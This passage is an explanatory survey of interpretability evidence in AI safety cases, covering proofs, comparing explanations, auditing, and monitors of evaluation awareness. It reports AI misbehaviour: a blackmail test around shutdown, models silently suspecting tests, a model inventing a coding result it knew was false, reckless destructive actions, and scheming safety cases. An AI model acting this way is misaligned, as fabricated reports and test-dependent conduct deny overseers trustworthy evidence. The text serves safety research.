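With K = 2 and a new error of 0.1 per layer, the bound after ten layers is about 102. The real errors may largely cancel out, but a proof can't use this unless someone can show with little computation why they do. Gross's team suspect that there is often no short explanation.

Researchers also had to write a new proof by hand for every network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) offers a way to avoid this in principle, with a general recipe for turning any crosscoder into a proof about the network it was trained on. A crosscoder is like a sparse autoencoder, but it rebuilds the activations of many layers from one set of features. So far the recipe gives useful bounds only for single MLP layers. For a whole model, the errors are too large to guarantee anything.

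Some of the error arises because several features act on the same neuron at once. In a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, the largest feature accounted for 30% of the total strength of the features acting on a typical neuron. Penalising such overlaps during training raised this to 80%, but also increased reconstruction loss by 20%. The penalty makes the proof's assumptions more accurate but doesn't yet give a bound for the whole model.

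Theorists have made more progress on why the group networks look as they do. *Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) proves that two-layer networks trained from very small initial weights learn this kind of task one basic representation at a time. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that training almost always drives each neuron to a single representation (and its mirror image, if the two differ), with weights of the simple, aligned form that Wu's team had observed. The second proof assumes that neurons square their inputs instead of applying ReLU. Its result supports the description of individual neurons but doesn't give a bound on any particular trained network.

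### Diagnosing a disagreement

Most disagreements between tests don't need a new theory, so researchers should first check that both tests used the same inputs and that the difference is larger than chance would be likely to produce. For example, scores of 85% and 81% on separate sets of 300 swaps differ by 4 points with a standard error of about 3, so the difference could be due to chance. If the disagreement is real, the two tests have probably measured different things, and averaging their scores would hide this. The table gives a starting point for five common patterns of disagreement.

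| Pattern | Likely cause | Next test | Weaker claim that still stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs match, but interventions fail | The network uses a different algorithm, or stores the variable somewhere else | Repeat the swaps at other layers and positions, then try a rival algorithm that predicts different results | The explanation predicts outputs on inputs like those tested |
| A learned swap works, but patching the whole state doesn't | The swap wakes a dormant pathway, or a flexible map does the computing | Run the same search on random weights and on an algorithm known to be false | Editing this direction can change the output |
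| The circuit score changes with the replacement value | The values remove different information, or some add misleading information | Score the empty circuit under each value, and specify which information the circuit has to supply | The circuit produces the behaviour when the rest of the network has the stated replacement values |
| Recovery is high, but completeness fails | Backups or opposing parts lie outside the circuit | Remove the circuit's parts from the full network and look for others that start to matter | The circuit can produce the average behaviour under this ablation |
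| Reconstruction is good, but single claims are false | Training rewards confabulated details that bring the rebuilt activation closer | Edit one claim, steer with the difference, and compare the effect with that of an unrelated edit | The explanation as a whole carries information about the activation |

The last column is what a researcher can report while the next test is running.

The group dispute doesn't fit any row because both explanations passed their own tests. The most useful experiment is then one where the explanations predict different results. If there isn't one, researchers can repeat the successful test on a network for which one of the explanations must be false, as Wu's team did with addition modulo 53.

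### Can two explanations both be faithful?

Two explanations can both be faithful if the less detailed one follows from the more detailed one. For example, "the network sorts the list" follows from "the network sorts the list in ascending order". "Each neuron uses one representation" and "each neuron responds to cosets" are also compatible, since both follow from the unified explanation. But "the network multiplies matrices" and "the network doesn't multiply matrices" describe the same step at the same level, so they can't both be true in the same sense. The conflict may be partly about what "multiplies" means. Chughtai and colleagues could recover the product matrix from the neurons' activations, which shows that the neurons contain the information but not that they calculate the product the way a textbook would.

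Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, give a precise definition of when two explanations are the same. They count two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Their test, called congruity, compares two networks without requiring anybody to know what either explanation is:

1. Make a variant of each network by altering parts outside its circuit, which shouldn't change how it does the task.
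2. Check whether each network's activations are more like those of its own variant than those of the other network. Activations count as alike if a linear map can turn one set into the other.
3. Repeat this n times and let s be the total number of times the answer is yes.

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

If the networks work differently, each network always resembles its own variant more, so s is 2n and congruity is 0. If they work the same way, each resembles its own variant more only about half the time, so s is close to n and congruity is close to 1.

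Sun and Toneva tested this on six hand-written programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list, and two look for duplicates by counting. Congruity was high for networks that ran the same program and averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting. The score therefore reflects that the sorting programs are the same explanation at a coarse level but different ones at a fine level.

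On the indirect object task, congruity averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. A few pairs from different families scored unexpectedly high, and the researchers could only guess at the reason.

They also argue that researchers can't sensibly say whether two explanations agree until they choose a level of detail, because definitions that ignore the level lead to absurd results. Researchers who claim that two explanations agree should therefore specify the level.

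The congruity test depends on knowing which parts of a network lie outside the circuit. If the identified circuit is incomplete, as the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small is, altering the other parts may change how the network does the task. The test also compares networks, so it can't settle a dispute between two explanations of the same network. Researchers could instead build two networks, each of which implements one of the explanations, and compare both with the original.

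Some explanations may remain tied even at a fixed level of detail, because many can fit one network perfectly. More demanding training doesn't necessarily help. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* reports that with noise added to the inputs during training, the average number of circuits fell from 52 to 29, but the average number of ways to interpret them rose from 107,000 to 285,000.

### Continuous auditing

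Peer reviewers accepted both of the conflicting papers, and the reconciliation appeared 20 months after the first. Lan and colleagues conclude that interpretability research needs continuous review after publication, and they propose a system with three parts:

- **A shared platform.** Researchers would post replications, failed attempts, criticisms and partial results there, and could revise them at any time.
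- **Guidelines.** Experts would turn the practices that prove useful on the platform into standards for auditors.
- **A record of dependencies.** For each claim, this would list the assumptions, experiments and other claims that it relies on.

The group dispute is a good argument for the record of dependencies. The experiment with addition modulo 53 weakens any claim that relies on Stander's interventions, but readers of the original paper could easily miss it because it appears in an appendix to a different one. A record would link the experiment to the claims it weakens.

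The case for guidelines is more mixed. Both teams had already followed most of the proposal's sample guidelines, including those on causal tests. The guideline most likely to have exposed the problem is to run the method on null baselines. Lan and colleagues warn that a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, and that nobody should rely on an auditing system before it has been shown to work in practice. They also acknowledge that the platform would need many active contributors.

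They describe the earlier papers as reconciled and attribute the conflict to differences in experimental method. The first claim somewhat overstates how completely the dispute ended, because Wu's team call their work a step towards unification and leave almost half of their networks unexplained. As for the second, the two teams used the same task and architecture and differed mainly in which properties of the neurons they measured.

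*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes five principles for inferring a mechanism from observations, so that separate findings can add up to shared knowledge. These principles could help a team avoid mistakes before it publishes, while continuous auditing would deal with those that remain.

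## What a safety case can rest on each test

People who decide whether to release a model need to know which claims about its safety the test results support. A safety case sets out the claims, the evidence and the argument connecting them, so that others can challenge it. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "this model can't copy itself to another computer". Evidence is a test result or some other record. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, usually by splitting the claim into smaller ones. Reviewers then search for defeaters, which are facts that would make a claim false or break its link with the evidence.

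### Where evidence from inside the network enters

Google DeepMind's published safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro claims that the model can't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. The argument has two steps:

1. To cause severe harm this way, a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and an awareness of its own situation.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

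The evidence for step 2 comes from tests of the model's behaviour on stand-in tasks. Step 1 relies partly on the idea that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled humans from doing severe damage. Six outside reviewers found reasons to doubt this, and *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) gives two examples. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike hit 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after faulty code sent four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. Neither incident required hiding anything, so a model with access to such systems might not need stealth to do severe damage.

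Both events were accidents, and Knight Capital lost less than the $1 billion that the reviewers used as a threshold for severe harm. The CrowdStrike outage is still enough to put step 1 in doubt. Better tests of Gemini's stealth, whether of its behaviour or its activations, couldn't remove that doubt, because the defeater concerns the systems around the model.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, sort the evidence in safety cases into seven families: empirical tests, comparisons with other systems, quantitative models of risk, expert judgement, formal proofs, records from real use, and mechanistic evidence. Mechanistic evidence links behaviour to what happens inside the model, for example by tracing features. Of the 112 studies they reviewed, only six used it explicitly and four more implicitly, while 42 used empirical tests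 explicitly and four more implicitly. Their search ended in August 2025, so it missed the most recent work.

Lee and colleagues think mechanistic evidence strongly supports two kinds of argument. The first explains why something went wrong and shows that a fix removes the cause, and the second shows that a system can't do something harmful. Explaining the failure is much easier, because researchers only have to find one mechanism and can often check it in other ways.

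Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, for example, investigated why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. They used natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in English but often get details wrong. The descriptions suggested that, well before writing any Russian, the model had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was really Russian. This led the researchers to suspect that some training prompts had been translated into English but their answers had not, and they later found such data. A safety case could cite the faulty data even if the descriptions had been wrong. A complete argument would also show that removing the data stops the behaviour.

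### Four claims and the tests that bear on them

| Claim | Tests that bear on it | Strength of a good result |
|---|---|---|
| "This mechanism is present" | Decoding, compared with null baselines; swaps with values absent from training | Strong for the information, moderate for the mechanism |
| "This mechanism drives the behaviour" | Patching whole activations, ablation and swaps, each with a matched control | Strong for the inputs tested |
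| "This monitor tracks the property" | Agreement on known cases, with rare ones scored separately; changes that should move the reading | Strong for cases like those tested, weak for others |
| "No other mechanism produces the harm" | Circuit recovery, ablation completeness, reconstruction, compact proofs | Weak for any one test |

One convincing demonstration is enough to support a claim that a mechanism is present, however much of the network remains unexamined. False positives are the main danger. Even when decoding beats its null baseline, only an intervention can show that the network has a mechanism that uses the decoded information.

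To show that the mechanism drives a behaviour, researchers have to change the mechanism and see the predicted effect on the behaviour. Matched edits elsewhere in the network shouldn't produce the same effect. If ablating the mechanism leaves the behaviour unchanged, that is only weak evidence against the claim, because backup components may have compensated.

A monitor raises an alarm when a model has some property, such as an intention to deceive. It doesn't have to explain anything, so prediction agreement is the right test for it, even though such agreement is weak evidence about mechanisms. The test requires known answers, and nobody can look up whether a model intended to deceive. Researchers can instead change something that should make the property more or less likely and check whether the monitor's reading changes accordingly. This supports a claim about the direction of change but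 not about how common the property is.

The claim that no other mechanism produces the harm is the hardest to support, because it covers all inputs and all pathways. Random tests may not include the rare inputs that matter, and a test on the right input may still fail to reveal the mechanism. If a second harmful mechanism operates on one input in 10,000, and a test on such an input has a 50% chance of revealing it, 10,000 independent random tests have a 61% chance of missing it.

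Circuit recovery and ablation completeness cover only the sampled inputs, and a harmful mechanism could be in the part of the activations that a reconstruction leaves out. Compact proofs can cover every input, but they don't yet give useful bounds for whole large models. Combining these tests makes a missed mechanism less likely but doesn't rule one out. Rather than claim that no other mechanism exists, a developer can more honestly claim that specified searches, on specified inputs, found none with an effect above a stated size.

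### Does good conduct depend on suspecting a test?

In one of Anthropic's safety tests, a model learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. The test checks whether the model will blackmail him. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 declined without mentioning that it might be in a test, but the autoencoder's descriptions of its activations suggested that it saw the scenario as contrived. If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, its good conduct there is weak evidence of how it will behave in real use. A safety case that relies on such tests must therefore include the claim that the model's good conduct doesn't depend on suspecting a test.

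Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to measure the model's suspicion that it was being tested. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, generated a description for each token, and had another model check whether any description treated the situation as a test. If one did, they counted the transcript as aware. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grading model on 97% of them.

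Nobody can observe the model's actual suspicion, so the experiment included three changes that should raise or lower it. The last column of the table gives another possible reason for each result.

| Change | Result | Another possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Compare tests with real use | Above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations; 2 of 50 transcripts (4%) from internal use of the coding tool Claude Code | The reading follows the subject matter |
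| Add or subtract a vector for "this is a test" | Rose and fell as predicted on all six evaluations | The autoencoder reads the added vector itself |
| Rewrite prompts to be more realistic | Equal or lower on all 11 evaluations, with several differences within noise | The new prompts look less like exam questions |

In seven of the ten evaluations above 5%, the model never mentioned a test. Spoken suspicion exceeded 5% only on the blackmail test. A developer who relied on what the model said would have missed most of these cases.

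The three results are fairly good evidence that the reading rises and falls with suspicion, since no single alternative explains all three as well. However, the reading may instead depend on subject matter, because both of the flagged Claude Code transcripts were about designing evaluations.

The figures are much weaker evidence of how often the model suspects a test. The 4% result for ordinary use comes from only 50 transcripts and is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation at 6% may be no different. Because one flagged description is enough to flag a transcript, small error rates can also produce many flagged transcripts. If the grader wrongly flagged 1% of descriptions independently, it would flag 39% of transcripts. The 4% result suggests that the grader's actual error rate on ordinary use was far lower, but the score still depends heavily on the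 number of tokens sampled. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the rule arbitrary and recommend using the scores only to compare evaluations or conditions.

The reading can also be too low, so a low reading is poor evidence that the model suspects nothing. On the blackmail test, it showed less suspicion than the model expressed in its response. One reason is that 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response. If the model spends 20 of 4,000 tokens discussing a possible test, 50 random tokens will include at least one of them only about 22% of the time. But descriptions of tokens right next to the stated suspicion didn't mention it either, so sampling more tokens might not help.

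These measurements support the claim that the monitor tracks suspicion, but only in the sense that its reading moves in the right direction. They don't compare the model's behavior with and without suspicion, so they don't support the claim that its good conduct is independent of suspicion. They do make it more important to establish that claim, because they suggest that the model often suspects a test without saying so.

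To test the claim about conduct, researchers must suppress the suspicion and count how often the model then misbehaves. Suppose a model misbehaves in none of 300 test runs normally and in 12 of 300 with the suspicion suppressed. If random edits of the same size have no such effect, its good conduct probably depends partly on what the researchers suppressed. If it misbehaves in none of 300 runs either way, any dependence is small on those tests. Even then, some suspicion might have survived the edit, and a measurement that can underestimate suspicion couldn't rule this out. The edit might also remove something else, such as the model's sense that a request is suspicious. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that Anthropic has studied whether suppressing such representations changes behaviour in one of its Mythos models.

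### When readers misuse internal evidence

People or models can draw the wrong conclusion from a sound measurement. Yoo (2026) tested this in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, with a language model as the reader. Qwen 2.5 7B wrote 600 audit reports, ten for each of 60 passages of AI policy, using a different package of evidence each time. Some packages contained surface evidence, such as notes and key sentences from the passage. Others contained internal evidence about how a second model, Gemma 2 2B, processed the passage, including feature labels and logit lens readings. A control package contained internal evidence from a different passage, and Qwen wasn't told about the switch.

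Human reviewers scored the reports for four of the packages from 1 to 5. A lower score is better for misuse of evidence.

| Evidence | Correctness | Grounding in the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal, from another passage | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

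Internal evidence alone made reports less useful and less closely tied to the text. Adding it to surface evidence made reports slightly more useful, but misuse increased in all 60 cases. The combined evidence was seven times as large as the surface evidence, so the gain may have come from having more material.

The clearest reason for caution comes from the control, where all 60 reports received the worst possible score for misuse. Even so, 39 of them scored at least 4 for correctness, because Qwen could still read the passage. Only three of those 39 warned that the evidence was weak. Counting citations wouldn't have exposed the problem either, because reports cited about ten pieces of evidence each whether or not the internal evidence belonged to the passage.

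Yoo also tested whether parts of Gemma had a causal role in answering simple questions about policy language. For questions about whether something is required or permitted, patching had a clear effect at two layers, but the effect disappeared when the prompt was reworded. For questions about who holds authority, no layer passed the test. The reports still relied heavily on readable labels such as "transparency", though the test gave no reason to treat these labels as causes.

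Both models were small, and the study didn't test human readers. The right answers were also in the passage, so internal evidence could add little, unlike in an audit of a model's hidden motives. Still, anyone preparing a safety case could copy the control by giving reviewers internal evidence from the wrong transcript. If reviewers find the case just as convincing, the internal evidence isn't contributing to their judgement.

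Every safety case contains simplifications. As another safeguard, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the case's developers list them and show that each is "true enough" for the decision. For example, the circuit for indirect objects in GPT-2 small may be true enough for predicting typical answers but not for a decision that depends on the network's mistakes, because the circuit doesn't reproduce most of them.

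Barrett and colleagues also want each argument tied to evidence, and they warn that a case can be coherent because it leaves out awkward facts. They prompt reviewers to ask, among other things, whether the case holds together only because somebody narrowed the system's boundary. Decision-makers would record what they don't understand and whether the decision depends on it. For example, they might not know how an evaluation works internally but need only its result.

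They tried the method on two scenarios, one of them about a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent. They found that looking for weak simplifications changed the system's design and the decision as well as the paperwork. They haven't yet tested whether their checks can tell a decision-maker who understands a case from one who doesn't.

### What Anthropic's reports cite

Anthropic's 2026 documents regularly use internal evidence, but mostly in a supporting role. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) argues claim by claim, starting with expectations based on earlier models and then turning to alignment tests of the current model. Another Anthropic risk report with the same structure adds the claim that the model couldn't undermine those tests. Exploratory interpretability is the sixth topic under that claim, after subjects such as the model's limited reliability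 on complex tasks and exercises with deliberately misaligned models. The word "exploratory" suggests that Anthropic didn't treat this evidence as decisive, though the order of topics doesn't measure their weight.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview first presents evidence from patterns of use, experience with earlier models and monitoring during training, then covers capabilities such as keeping secrets. Three days after publication, Anthropic corrected its description of one test to say that it had covered a key component of the monitoring system, not the whole system. The correction narrowed the claims that the test could support, and reviewers of a safety case should look for details of this kind.

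In these documents, internal evidence adds most when a behaviour is visible but the reason for it isn't. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Its interpretability analyses indicate the model was aware that these actions were transgressive. The summary of risk in Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) relies on a comparison with the more capable Fable 5. Anthropic had judged Fable 5 to pose very low alignment risk, and Opus 5 showed no new worrying properties.

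Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, one model with two sets of safeguards, presents the internal evidence as a check on how far to trust its behavioural assessment. A Claude-based investigator read transcripts along with descriptions from a natural language autoencoder and looked for places where the model's internal state didn't match its output. Another step grouped the findings into patterns, which people reviewed.

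In one coding session, the model had no way to run code but wrote that its second strategy "wins decisively" in its runs. The transcript alone shows that this was false. According to the autoencoder's descriptions, the model apparently also knew it was inventing the result. In a long simulated conversation with an emotionally dependent user, the model behaved well, but the descriptions characterized the conversation as a graded exercise, even though nobody had mentioned grading.

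In two of the patterns, the model suspected a test. In some transcripts, it did so silently and behaved well. In others, it thought somebody was testing whether it would refuse a request and complied anyway, so suspicion doesn't guarantee good conduct. But most of the transcripts came from an early version of the model, and Anthropic chose them because its monitoring had flagged them as concerning. We can't tell from them how common either pattern is, or how the released model behaves when it suspects nothing.

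Anthropic concluded that none of the patterns indicated a significant misalignment concern. In the same card, it raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm due to misalignment from very low to low. It attributed the change to uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Those incidents are evidence about behaviour.

### How much weight should internal evidence carry?

Barez and colleagues distinguish pragmatic interpretability, which aims at progress on specific safety tasks, from ambitious interpretability, which aims at complete understanding. On the pragmatic view, a method only has to help with the task. The discovery of the faulty language data is a strong example because the researchers used the method to decide where to look and could then verify the answer. Practical success is much less reassuring when researchers can't check the answer this way.

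*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes a more demanding practical goal, that interpretability methods beat black-box baselines at finding and fixing flaws. For detecting whether a model suspected it was being tested, an obvious baseline is to ask it afterwards. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues object that the question could prompt the model to notice clues it had missed earlier, and that a deceptive model could lie. These are good reasons to expect that reading the model's internals would work better, but a direct comparison is needed to show that it does.

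The argument for requiring near-complete understanding is strongest for claims of absence. If safety depends on the network having no other harmful mechanism, any unexplained part could undermine the claim. But most decisions don't depend on claims this broad. A developer who uses a monitor to choose transcripts for human review needs to know how often the monitor misses problems, not how every layer works. Requiring near-complete understanding for every use would discard useful evidence and could delay decisions indefinitely.

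Barez and colleagues favour treating internal evidence as one of several layers of protection rather than as a guarantee. This makes sense if the layers fail in different cases. If behavioural tests and an internal monitor each miss 10% of problems and their failures are independent, together they miss 1%, but they still miss 10% if they both miss the same problems. Developers should therefore measure how often both miss the same problem instead of multiplying the two rates.

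A model's suspicion that it is being tested is a hard case for this view, because it casts doubt on the behavioural evidence itself. Internal evidence can weaken a behavioural argument in this case even if it isn't strong enough to replace it. Opus 4.6 apparently suspected a test in seven evaluations without saying so. Good results on those evaluations still support the claim that it behaves well in situations it may recognise as tests. Extending that claim to real use would require evidence of how it behaves without that suspicion.
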